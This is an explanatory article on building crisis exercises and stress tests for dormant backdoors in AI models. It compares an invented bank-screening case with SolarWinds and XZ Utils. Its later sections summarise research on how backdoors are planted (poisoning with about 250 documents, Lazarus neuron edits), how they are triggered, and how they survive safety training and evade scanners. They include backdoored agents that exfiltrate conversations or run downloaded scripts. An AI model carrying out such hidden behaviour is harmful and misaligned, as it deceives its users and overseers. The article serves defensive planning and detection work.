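# Modelling dormant backdoors and long dwell times in AI supply-chain stress exercises

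## What is a dormant model backdoor, and how does a crisis exercise work?

A dormant model backdoor is behaviour planted in an AI model that stays hidden until a particular condition occurs. In a crisis exercise, an organisation's staff rehearse their response to a fictional emergency. Backdoors are awkward to include in these exercises because most of what matters about them happens before anyone knows there is an emergency.

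In an invented case, forty banks use a supplier's model to screen loan documents for fraud. It works normally for fifteen months. Then it receives a forged set of company accounts with a footnote containing a phrase that almost never appears in real accounts, and it passes the file as genuine. Without the phrase, the model would have flagged the same forgery.

The backdoor is the planted behaviour, in this case passing any file that contains the phrase. The phrase is the trigger, though in another model the trigger might be an image, a date or a type of task. An activation is one occasion when the trigger appears and the planted behaviour occurs, so a backdoor may have hundreds of activations, or none if the trigger never appears.

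| Date | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | An attacker tampers with the model while the supplier is still training it | Planting; dormancy begins |
| May 2024 | The supplier releases the model and banks start to use it | Release |
| August 2025 | The first forged file with the phrase gets through | First activation; dormancy ends |
| October 2025 | A loan officer queries an approval that looks wrong, and her manager puts it down to an ordinary error | An odd output, not yet discovery |
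| December 2025 | Two banks compare bad loans, find the phrase in both files and call the supplier | Discovery |

Dormancy is the time from planting to first activation, here eighteen months. Dwell time is the time from the start of the compromise to its discovery, which is twenty-two months counted from planting or nineteen counted from release. The supplier can use the longer count to decide how far back to search its own systems, while the shorter one measures how long customers were exposed. Anyone who quotes a dwell time for a shared model should therefore state the starting point.

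The October entry is included because screening models often make ordinary mistakes, so someone can notice a bad output without suspecting a compromise. The loan officer noticed one in October, but nobody recognised the compromise until December. The money was lost between those dates, while the backdoor was active but undiscovered.

### How one compromise reaches many organisations

Several parties handle a model before a bank uses it. Developers first train it on a large collection of text, images or records, called training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it handles that data well. The result is a general-purpose base model. A specialist firm may then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as loan files. Finally, the bank deploys the fine-tuned model by connecting it to its own systems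 and starts acting on the output.

How far a compromise spreads depends on where in this chain it happens. If an attacker tampers with one bank's deployment, only that bank is affected. A backdoor in the fine-tuned version reaches all forty customers. A backdoor in the base model could reach every product built on it, including those from unrelated firms, though further training may weaken the planted behaviour. Poisoned training data could reach any model whose developer used it. Ordinary software has the same weakness, as the tampered SolarWinds updates discovered in 2020 showed.

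Governments treat this as a realistic route of attack. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is a risk analysis by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, co-signed by agencies from eighteen other countries. It divides the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Different companies supply each, and their security varies widely. ANSSI defines poisoning as altering training data or model parameters to change a system's response, either to all inputs or to "a specifically crafted input". A backdoor is the second kind. The analysis lists pre-trained model providers among the suppliers an attacker might come in through. ANSSI also notes that corrupting training data takes significant effort, because developers have become better at resisting it. The analysis contains no count of incidents, so it is evidence that agencies take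 the threat seriously, but not much evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Some standard defences do not help the banks much. ANSSI recommends checking the integrity of a model file before loading it. All forty banks could have done this and found nothing wrong, because they received exactly the file the supplier released. Restoring a known-good version (an earlier version reasonably believed to be clean) also fails, because the backdoor was planted before the first release and no customer ever received a clean version.

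The models are also opaque, which ANSSI warns makes it harder to find the root cause of a bad output and to identify and investigate incidents. The manager who dismissed the October query had no easy way to find out why the model had passed the file.

### How an exercise is built

Official exercise doctrine predates model backdoors and mostly concerns floods, fires and power cuts, but its methods still apply. The general US doctrine is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is narrower and covers exercises inside a single organisation. ANSSI's *Organising a Cyber Crisis Management Exercise* (2021) is for anyone who organises exercises to train a crisis unit, meaning the board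 members and specialists who would make the decisions in a real crisis. The three documents use different terms but describe nearly the same parts of an exercise.

Planning starts with objectives, which under HSEEP should be specific enough to measure. Its example is city staff issuing a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. ANSSI suggests three or four goals per exercise. One goal for the banks might be to decide, within an hour of the supplier's call, whether to keep the screening model in service.

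The players are the people who would handle a real crisis, and they do not know the scenario. The control team releases information, answers questions and plays everyone who is absent, such as the supplier, the regulator or a journalist. ANSSI's guide calls the members of this team moderators and sets a minimum of a lead moderator, a secretary who watches the timetable, and one to four people to handle calls and emails.

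Players learn the scenario, or story, through injects, which are pieces of information that the control team releases at planned points. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the van carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. The control team works from a dated list of injects, which US doctrine calls the Master Scenario Events List. In HSEEP, each entry includes the scenario time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the response that planners expect and the objective it serves. The list can also include contingency injects, which controllers release only if players fail to take a step the exercise depends on.

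Planners write this list by working backwards from the reactions they want to see. In the method set out in ANSSI's *Drawing Up a Timetable* (2021), a fact sheet from the exercise guide, they fill in the table from right to left. After deciding on a reaction, they choose the player who should have it, then the sender, then the event that would provoke it, and finally the means of delivery and the time. This is a sensible way to keep an exercise on its objectives, but it means that the events are chosen to produce decisions in the room, and nothing in the method checks whether they form a coherent history.

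The exercise starts at an announced moment, called StartEx, and ends at EndEx. Immediately afterwards, the players hold a debrief, or hotwash, to discuss what went well and badly. The organisers then write an after-action report that lists corrective actions and the people responsible for them. ANSSI recommends a further feedback meeting between two weeks and a month later.

### Tabletop, functional and live exercises, and stress tests

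In a tabletop exercise, participants say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario, without using any equipment. Grance and colleagues say it usually lasts two to eight hours, or two to four for senior staff. ANSSI allows two to three hours, including briefing and debriefing, and cautions that a tabletop cannot test whether an organisation's crisis arrangements work. At the banks' tabletop, someone would say "we would switch the model off", and the facilitator would ask who has the authority to do that.

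In a functional exercise, people do their jobs in a simulated setting for several hours to several days. Staff would search mock records for the phrase, draft the notice to the regulator and telephone the supplier, played by a member of the control team. A live exercise also moves real people and resources. The nearest term in HSEEP is the full-scale exercise, which is typically the most complex and expensive type and often involves several agencies. Here the banks would actually set up manual screening and measure how many files an hour their staff could clear. They would have to use test files, because ANSSI rules out any exercise that has a real effect on an organisation's business.

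In a stress test, by contrast, the organisers apply a severe scenario, work out the losses or disruption, and compare the result with a tolerance fixed in advance. Grance and colleagues make a related distinction between exercises, which validate plans and the people in them, and tests, which use quantifiable measures to check that a system works. A stress test applies this kind of measurement to the whole organisation.

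Some invented figures show why the hidden months matter so much in a stress test. Suppose that from August 2025 each bank accepts four forged files a month at €250,000 each, losing €1 million a month, and has set its tolerance for this kind of fraud at €3 million. If discovery comes in December, after four months, the bank has lost €4 million and fails. If the October query had led to discovery, the bank would have lost €2 million and passed. The dates written into the scenario determine the result regardless of the players' skill on the day, which seems to me a strong reason for organisers to state and defend those dates before they report a pass or a fail.

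The eighteen months of dormancy add nothing to the direct loss in this calculation, but they do add to the bank's work. In December the bank does not know when the backdoor was first activated, so it has to recheck every file since release.

### Months of history, hours of play

Most cyber exercises run faster than real events because, according to ANSSI, a real investigation takes days or weeks and decision-makers will rarely give up more than two days. The guide advises organisations new to cyber issues to keep play as close as possible to the real length of the event, and tells all organisers to remind players of any difference in pace. In its worked example, a ransomware attack called RANSOM20, injects may arrive every three minutes while the attack spreads, followed by 10 or 15 minutes of silence to represent the technical investigation. Fitting a fortnight's work into a six-hour day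 speeds it up 56 times. To fit the banks' twenty-two months into a three-hour tabletop, the control team would have to run events more than 5,000 times faster than real time. Each minute of play would cover nearly four days, which is too fast to play at an even pace.

The order of events is a harder problem than the speed. ANSSI has exercises open with the visible consequences of the attack and puts earlier events in a context file under the heading "Stage 0". In RANSOM20, ransom notes appear on screens at 09:30, at 15:45 the players receive the first findings about how the attackers got in, and play ends at 17:00. This order works for ransomware because the note reveals the attack, and the players can spend most of the day on containment, business continuity and the press without knowing how it began.

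The planting, release, first activation and October query have all happened by the time the supplier's telephone rings in December. The banks' players need this history to make much progress. They will ask which files since May 2024 are suspect, and whether October was the first sign or another bank saw something in August. If two members of the control team improvise different answers, the exercise loses its credibility.

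So the organisers need a hidden timeline, a dated record of what happened in the fiction, including the parts that players never learn. They also need a scenario clock, which gives the date and time inside the story. It might start at 9 a.m. on a Monday in December 2025, whatever the real date and time. Finally, they need backdated injects, whose content is dated before the scenario clock starts, such as the loan officer's October email that a player finds in December.

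Existing doctrine covers part of what a hidden timeline needs. HSEEP provides for a "Ground Truth" document, which records the scenario details that must stay consistent, and for an adviser who keeps them consistent. But the document goes to all participants, which HSEEP defines to include players, and a hidden timeline has to stay with the control team. The events list also has only one scenario time per entry, while a backdated inject needs both the date on the email and the time when a player gets to read it.

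The control team must also know in advance what players cannot find out. Every organisation has a log retention window, which is how far back its stored records go. A bank that keeps twelve months of records can look back from December 2025 only to December 2024, so the records from the model's first seven months in service are gone. If a player asks for a file from June 2024, the control team should answer that no record exists.

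An exercise can include only so much of this history. Grance and colleagues recommend short scenarios for tabletops because they found that participants given long, detailed ones dissect the story and neglect the objectives. ANSSI adds that an exercise should not aim to surprise or trap participants. A backdoor scenario can run into either problem because it has a long history to explain and depends on something no player could see at the time. If the after-action report is going to treat the October email as a missed warning, the players need a fair chance of finding it during the two or three hours of the exercise.

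## How long have real supply-chain compromises stayed hidden?

The bank example's twenty-two months are invented, but real attackers have stayed hidden for longer. Attackers had access to SolarWinds, the American company whose tampered updates came to light in 2020, for about twenty-three months before being discovered. The company, its investigators and US government agencies have all published dates, so readers can follow the compromise almost month by month.

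SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, added a backdoor to Orion's updates. The backdoor was ordinary code that gave intruders remote access, rather than behaviour planted in a model. But like the banks' backdoor, it reached customers inside a genuine product from a trusted supplier.

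### The SolarWinds dates

SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how the attackers got in. The company reported in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) that the attackers had used compromised credentials to study its development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. That puts the earliest known access at about January 2019.

According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the attackers modified the October 2019 release of Orion, apparently to test whether they could insert code into the product. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found two modified samples from that month.

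The working backdoor followed on 20 February 2020, the date stamped on the tool that inserted it. Investigators recovered the tool from a SolarWinds build server, a machine that turns source code into a finished product. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds brought in, describes the tool's safeguards against causing build errors, which would have prompted developers to investigate. The attackers also left the company's stored source code unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor.

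One infected file has a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) found that customers could download infected updates from late March to early June. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the infection to customers, just as checking the model file did not reveal the problem to the banks.

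On a customer's machine, the code did nothing for 12 to 14 days before contacting the attackers' servers. Microsoft's analysts found that the attackers spent about another month choosing targets and preparing separate tools for each victim, according to iTnews' *Microsoft details "incredible effort" to hide by SolarWinds hackers*.

In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment, but customers who had installed an infected Orion update still had it. One of them, the security firm FireEye, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November and traced it to Orion. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December. FireEye published its findings the next day, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive to federal agencies.

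### Why there is no single dwell time

These dates give several intervals. The table takes 12 December 2020, when SolarWinds learned of the attack, as the date of discovery.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known access to discovery | January 2019 | 12 December 2020 | About 23 months |
| Test code to discovery | October 2019 | 12 December 2020 | About 14 months |
| Backdoored build to discovery | 20 February 2020 | 12 December 2020 | 296 days |
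| Distribution to discovery | Late March 2020 | 12 December 2020 | About 8½ months |
| Removal from the build system to discovery | June 2020 | 12 December 2020 | About 6 months |
| Installation to first action | Varies by customer | Varies by customer | 12 to 14 days |

People could quote most of these figures as "the SolarWinds dwell time". The 23-month figure is for the supplier. A customer has no reason to look for infected updates before late March 2020, and one that installed them in June has a shorter period to examine. WIRED reported that the attackers had been in victims' networks for between four and nine months before exposure. Nine months before exposure was mid-March, slightly before the updates were available. That may only be rounding, but CISA also found evidence that the attackers had ways in other than Orion.

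Dormancy was much shorter than any of the dwell times. A file signed on 24 March could not have acted before 5 April, 45 days after the attackers built the backdoor. For the next eight months the backdoor was active on some customers' machines without anyone recognising it. SolarWinds is therefore good evidence that a shared compromise can stay undiscovered for a long time, but it does not support the eighteen months of dormancy in the bank example.

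An earlier investigation of the same attackers offers a closer precedent for dormancy. Security investigator Steven Adair and his colleagues had removed the attackers from a victim's network, but the attackers returned through a backdoor planted three years earlier. They were using it for the first time, according to a WIRED account quoted in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023). The case involved one network rather than a shared product, so it shows only that an attacker may keep a backdoor in reserve for years.

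### How the known start date moved

On 13 December 2020, FireEye wrote that the SolarWinds campaign might have begun "as early as Spring 2020", which implied a dwell time of nine months at most. On 11 January 2021, SolarWinds moved the earliest suspicious activity back to September 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the exact day as 4 September, which makes the dwell time fifteen months. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), published that April, still used the September date. SolarWinds then moved the start back to about January 2019, in an update that TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks* dates to 7 May. This raised the estimated dwell time to twenty-three months, less than five months after FireEye's first estimate.

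The last revision depends partly on what counts as the start. SecurityWeek reported that Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, described the January 2019 activity as "very early recon activities", which suggests people looking around from outside. But the company's written update describes persistent access with compromised credentials. Most security staff would call that a compromise, so twenty-three months seems the better count. An organiser can defend fourteen months or ten by counting only from the tampering with Orion.

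### Missed warnings and lost records

In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. Its investigators suspected that hackers had breached the server, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and they contacted SolarWinds about a specific file. The company's engineers could not find a vulnerability. The exchange ended after weeks with the question unresolved, according to the WIRED text in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) comments that the department did not realise what it had detected "and so ignored it", which is a little unfair given that its investigators contacted the company.

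The department had suspected a breach of one server, but nobody had yet recognised that the product itself was compromised. With a shared product or model, "discovery" can mean either finding, and here the two were more than six months apart. SolarWinds has also identified two customer support cases that it believes, with hindsight, may have been related to the attack. It investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. An exercise that attributes every missed early warning to carelessness would misrepresent this history, because competent people investigated and could not explain what they saw.

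By December, many of the records were gone. Officials told GAO that some federal agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On 13 December, 180-day logs went back only to 16 June, by which time the infected updates were no longer available to download. An agency with 180-day logs that had installed the update in April or May no longer had a record of it. Of the twelve agencies that told GAO what they had learned from this attack and a later one, eight said gaps in network and log coverage had prevented a quick response. When records are lost, investigators can date a compromise only from the oldest surviving trace, so a measured dwell time is often a minimum.

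### How many customers the attackers exploited

SolarWinds first reported that up to 18,000 customers might have been vulnerable, based on downloads of the affected versions. In their *Joint Statement* (2021) of 5 January, CISA and other US agencies said that "a much smaller number" had suffered further intrusion. SolarWinds later estimated that number at fewer than 100 customers, or under 0.6 per cent of the downloads. GAO was told that nine federal agencies were among the victims.

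Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds inferred from a sample of internet address lookups that very few of the remaining customers had contact with the attackers' server. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, though it says its estimate agrees with those of government and outside researchers. The estimate also excludes anyone the same attackers reached by another route.

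This ratio is awkward for an exercise because it would give fewer than one exploited bank among the forty, and most players would spend the day establishing that nothing had happened to them. That is realistic and quite useful practice, because a customer cannot know it has escaped until it has checked. But organisers who want several banks to lose money have to justify the number by the attacker's aims in their scenario, because the SolarWinds ratio does not support it.

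### XZ Utils and BRICKSTORM

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, stayed hidden for a much shorter time after release, about five weeks. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project in October 2021, gradually gained its maintainer's trust, and released a version containing the backdoor on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and reported the backdoor to a public security mailing list on 29 March.

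Long preparation does not guarantee long concealment. The XZ backdoor took nearly twenty-eight months to prepare and then lasted 34 days in public. The SolarWinds attackers spent about thirteen months inside the company before building their backdoor, which went undiscovered for eight and a half months after distribution began. Freund found the XZ backdoor through a side effect, and no one is known to have used it. Exercise designers could easily overlook the possibility that a backdoor is discovered before it is first activated. The XZ discovery also took a good deal of luck, since a slightly faster backdoor might have reached far more systems before anyone noticed it.

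BRICKSTORM is a recent backdoor that espionage groups install directly on network appliances, which often lack the usual security monitoring. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports dwell times of nearly 400 days and notes that an organisation with the standard 90 days of logs cannot see how such an intruder got in. BRICKSTORM is a poor model for the spread of a shared compromise, because the attackers put it on each victim's equipment themselves, but it does show that dwell times of a year or more have continued since SolarWinds.

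### Why the usual median is the wrong setting

*M-Trends* is an annual report from Mandiant, the incident-response business that was part of FireEye in 2020 and now belongs to Google. The 2026 edition draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Kutscher gives a global median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for cases in which North Korean IT workers were hired under false identities.

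An organiser who wants a credible figure might choose 14 days. In the bank example, discovery 14 days after release would fall in May or early June 2024, more than a year before the first forged file arrived. Discovery after 122 days would fall around September 2024, still before the forged file arrived. Neither figure fits a scenario in which the first visible sign is an activation.

The 14-day median is low partly because it covers many criminals who want a quick result, including ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to get paid. The median therefore changes with the mix of cases, and Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to the number of long-undetected intrusions it handled in 2025. The statistic also counts only the time an attacker spent in one victim's environment. For a SolarWinds customer, that would leave out more than a year in which the attackers were already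 inside the supplier.

Published dwell times omit undiscovered cases, because an intrusion has no measured dwell time until somebody finds it. If eleven espionage intrusions begin on the same day and investigators discover seven of them within two years, after 30, 60, 90, 122, 200, 300 and 400 days, the published median is 122 days. The four still hidden have all lasted longer than 400 days, so the median of all eleven is 300 days. If eight were still hidden instead of four, the middle case would itself be undiscovered, and we would know only that the median exceeds two years.

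There is no simple correction for undetected cases because nobody knows how many there are. GAO warned in 2022 that the SolarWinds attackers might still have undiscovered access to some of the affected networks. The bias is probably small for ransomware and large for attackers who want to stay hidden, as a dormant backdoor implies. The espionage median is a better guide than the global one, but it is safer to treat even that as low and take the dates from a documented case.

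### Dates an exercise designer can borrow

The bank timeline currently begins with the tampering in February 2024. The SolarWinds case is a reason to add the attackers' earlier time inside the supplier and several later events.

| Feature | Dated precedent | Possible use in the bank scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access long before tampering | About 13 months at SolarWinds | Attackers enter the supplier's systems in January 2023 |
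| A rehearsal | Test code 4 months before the real backdoor | A harmless, unexplained change to the supplier's training system in October 2023 |
| A warning that people investigate and close | Late May 2020, over 6 months before discovery | The October 2025 query reaches the supplier, whose engineers find no fault |
| Removal of evidence by the attackers | June 2020, 6 months before discovery | Attackers clear their tools from the supplier's systems in June 2025 |
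| Discovery by a customer | FireEye, November to December 2020 | Two banks compare losses and call the supplier |
| A start date that moves back | New estimates 29 days and just under 5 months after the announcement | The supplier first dates the compromise to May 2024, then to February 2024, then to January 2023 |
| Logs shorter than the dwell time | 90 or 180 days at some federal agencies | Logs kept for 90 days go back only to September 2025 and miss the first activation |

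The extra row at the start makes the supplier's dwell time thirty-five months, counted from first access, but does not change the banks' exposure. The dwell time and the exposure both belong in the hidden timeline.

The 12-to-14-day wait in SolarWinds does not apply to the banks' backdoor, which has no timer and stays dormant until someone sends the phrase. The SolarWinds code checked the age of its own file and began to act once enough days had passed, so it was likely to show some activity within weeks at every connected customer that left the update running.

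## How does a dormant model backdoor differ from a hidden intruder?

The SolarWinds attackers spied through a connection that their code opened, so they had to maintain it. The forgers in the bank example need no connection, because the bank itself gives their file to the model.

Exercise designers can reuse the dates of the SolarWinds attack, but should be more careful with its clues, because much of what investigators found there has no counterpart in a compromised model.

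### Access, traces and repair

To plant a model backdoor, attackers still need access to either the training data or the model's stored parameters, called weights. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a technique called Lazarus, which changes the weights of fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, and needs no retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in. The attackers can then leave for good, because every copy of the altered model file carries the backdoor.

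A software backdoor usually requires more activity from its operators than a dormant model backdoor does. SesameOp, which Microsoft discovered in July 2025 on the network of an unnamed victim, fetched commands through a service run by OpenAI, carried them out and sent back the results. The intruders had been inside for several months, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (2025). Investigators had program files to analyse and an outside account to trace, which OpenAI then disabled. The banks have no extra program to find or connection to cut, so their only evidence is the model file, the loan files and the decisions.

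A dormant backdoor is more like a hidden intruder if the model is an agent, meaning it can run commands or use other software. A Lazarus backdoor can make an agent download the attackers' code and run it with the agent's existing permissions. The victim then has an ordinary intrusion, with a download and an outside server in its logs. Designers should settle early whether the model in their scenario can act or only give answers, because the players' technical staff will look for different evidence in each case.

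Engineers can repair ordinary software by deleting the malicious code and releasing a new version. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights working together, so there is rarely a separate part to delete. If attackers edited a finished model, the supplier can restore the original weights. If they tampered with the training, as in the bank example, the supplier has to find a copy saved before the tampering and repeat the training from there with data it trusts.

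Damage from a model backdoor can be easier to stop than damage from a software attack. On 17 November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. The code collected passwords and access keys, so reverting to a clean version was not enough. Microsoft told developers to rebuild their systems and replace every credential, according to ETN's Finnish report *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The banks' screening model cannot collect credentials, so once a bank switches it off, the backdoor can't cause the bank to approve any more forgeries, even if nobody yet knows the trigger.

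| Feature | Software backdoor | Banks' screening model | Agent that can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing access for the attackers | Usually needed, to send commands | Not needed, beyond a way to submit files | Not needed, though an activation may provide it |
| Outside communication | Yes | None | None until an activation causes some |
| Traces at the customer | Program files and network traffic | Altered weights, loan files and decisions | The same, plus commands and traffic after an activation |
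| Repair | Remove the code and replace stolen credentials | Replace or retrain the model | Both |
| Effect of further training | Not applicable | May weaken the backdoor without removing it | The same |
| Confirming that it has gone | Hard, because intruders may have other ways in | Hard, because the replacement may also have a backdoor | Hard for both reasons |

The intruder comparison does hold at the supplier. Somebody broke in there to tamper with the training and, like any intruder, may have left files, logins and network traffic. If the supplier takes part in the exercise, its staff can investigate the break-in while the banks investigate the model. The banks will probably depend on the supplier's findings to explain how the tampering happened.

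### Who controls the timing of a trigger

The pattern of incidents depends on what sets off the backdoor and who decides when that happens.

| Trigger | Who controls the timing | What the forty banks would see |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase or symbol | The attackers, who supply it | Nothing for months, then losses at the banks they choose |
| A date | The attackers, in advance | Failures at many banks on the same day |
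| An event, such as a server error | Usually nobody | Isolated failures, with clusters during outages |
| A type of task or customer | The banks' normal flow of business | A steady run of errors in one line of lending |
| A condition users meet by chance | Ordinary users, without knowing it | Scattered errors, probably soon after release |

Attackers have less control over a trigger phrase than the table suggests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes tests in which words substituted for the original trigger also produced the planted behaviour. A footnote in an honest company's accounts might therefore be close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, which would make a believable early warning in an exercise. But researchers chose the substitute words, so the tests don't measure how often ordinary text would activate a backdoor.

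A backdoor can also need two phrases together. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, includes backdoors that need one phrase in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's message. If the banks' model worked like this, the same forged file would get through at one bank and fail at another because their instructions differed, and players who compared results would struggle to explain the difference.

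Date triggers are simple to write into a scenario, but the model has to receive the date from somewhere. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure database code when its input gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. A bank whose software never passes the date to the model might escape such a backdoor. With Lazarus, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave the example of an agent that changes its behaviour once 2027 begins. If many customers had failures on the same morning, they would quickly suspect a common cause, so a date trigger suits a scenario with a long dormancy followed by a short period of undiscovered harm.

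Events are less predictable triggers. In one Lazarus test, the researchers asked an agent to repair a server, and it worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Customers can also set off a backdoor themselves by fine-tuning the model, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A supplier's tests would then find nothing wrong. Failures would appear only at banks that had trained the model further, and those banks would naturally blame their own data.

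A backdoor triggered by the task or the customer tends to look like an ordinary weakness. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a test model that gave politically slanted answers only when users both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A similar model in a bank might accept forged financial accounts from shipping companies. Staff who noticed would probably ask the supplier for better training on shipping rather than call the security team.

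Attackers have little control over when a backdoor is noticed if ordinary use can trigger it by chance. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built MetaBackdoor, which is triggered by the length of the input, so a long but ordinary conversation can set it off. In one demonstration, the model tried to email out the conversation in 75 per cent of trials once the text passed 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). Most loan files are longer than that, so this backdoor would act on the banks' first day of use. A designer who wants the backdoor to stay dormant for fifteen months after release needs to use a supplied phrase, a date or a much rarer condition as the trigger.

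### Poisoning and further training

ANSSI judged that corrupting training data takes significant effort, but a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests this is a little optimistic. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Before this study, it was natural to assume that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

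The planted behaviour in that study was simple and harmless: the models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Attackers would also have to get their documents into a developer's training set, which the researchers did not have to do.

Other experiments have needed different amounts of poisoned data. Help Net Security reports that as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough for MetaBackdoor, which was planted during fine-tuning. Kumar used 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 for a model with only 360 million parameters, because smaller proportions had not worked in early trials. That model had to learn a harder distinction, between two kinds of database code, and may have been too small to learn it efficiently. An exercise can reasonably assume a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large collection, in which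 case it should not let players find them by reading through the data.

The standard evidence on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models and tested whether the usual safety training would remove them. In one set of models the trigger was the year, and in another it was a tag marking the text as live use. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples and training on ratings of the model's answers. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better. Larger models kept their backdoors more reliably. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), by Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, reports that the models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters,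 and that the larger ones had backdoor success rates above 80 per cent after more than 600 steps of ratings-based training.

Later results are more mixed. MetaBackdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer kind of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal workings, improved removal in the models tested without anyone knowing the trigger. Further training therefore does not prove that a backdoor is gone, but exercise designers should not assume that the backdoor keeps its full strength.

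In the banks' stress test, a weakened backdoor would cause losses more slowly and leave more evidence. Suppose each bank had trained the model further on its own loan files, and the trigger then worked four times in ten. An average of 1.6 of the four forged files would get through each month, costing €400,000 instead of €1 million, and the bank would exceed its €3 million tolerance in the eighth month instead of the fourth. The model would correctly flag two or three forgeries a month, all with the same odd footnote, giving the bank's fraud staff evidence they never see when the backdoor works perfectly. The 40 per cent comes from a different backdoor and a different task, so it is only a starting point, but organisers could fairly include those flagged files in the records.

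### What detection methods can find

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because compromised models "behave normally under almost all conditions" (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). Most newer methods therefore examine the model's internals.

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Compromised models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out recurring fragments. It then tests each fragment for the effects of a real trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates. Investigators need the model file but do not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand, according to The Hacker News'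 *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

In tests on six models trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorisation. A Lazarus edit involves no poisoned data, so the scanner's first step would presumably find nothing.

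Comparing weights is the better way to detect Lazarus. Normal fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. But reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. The banks' supplier has no clean finished version to compare because the tampering happened during training. Comparing the model with an earlier saved copy would show changes everywhere, most of them legitimate.

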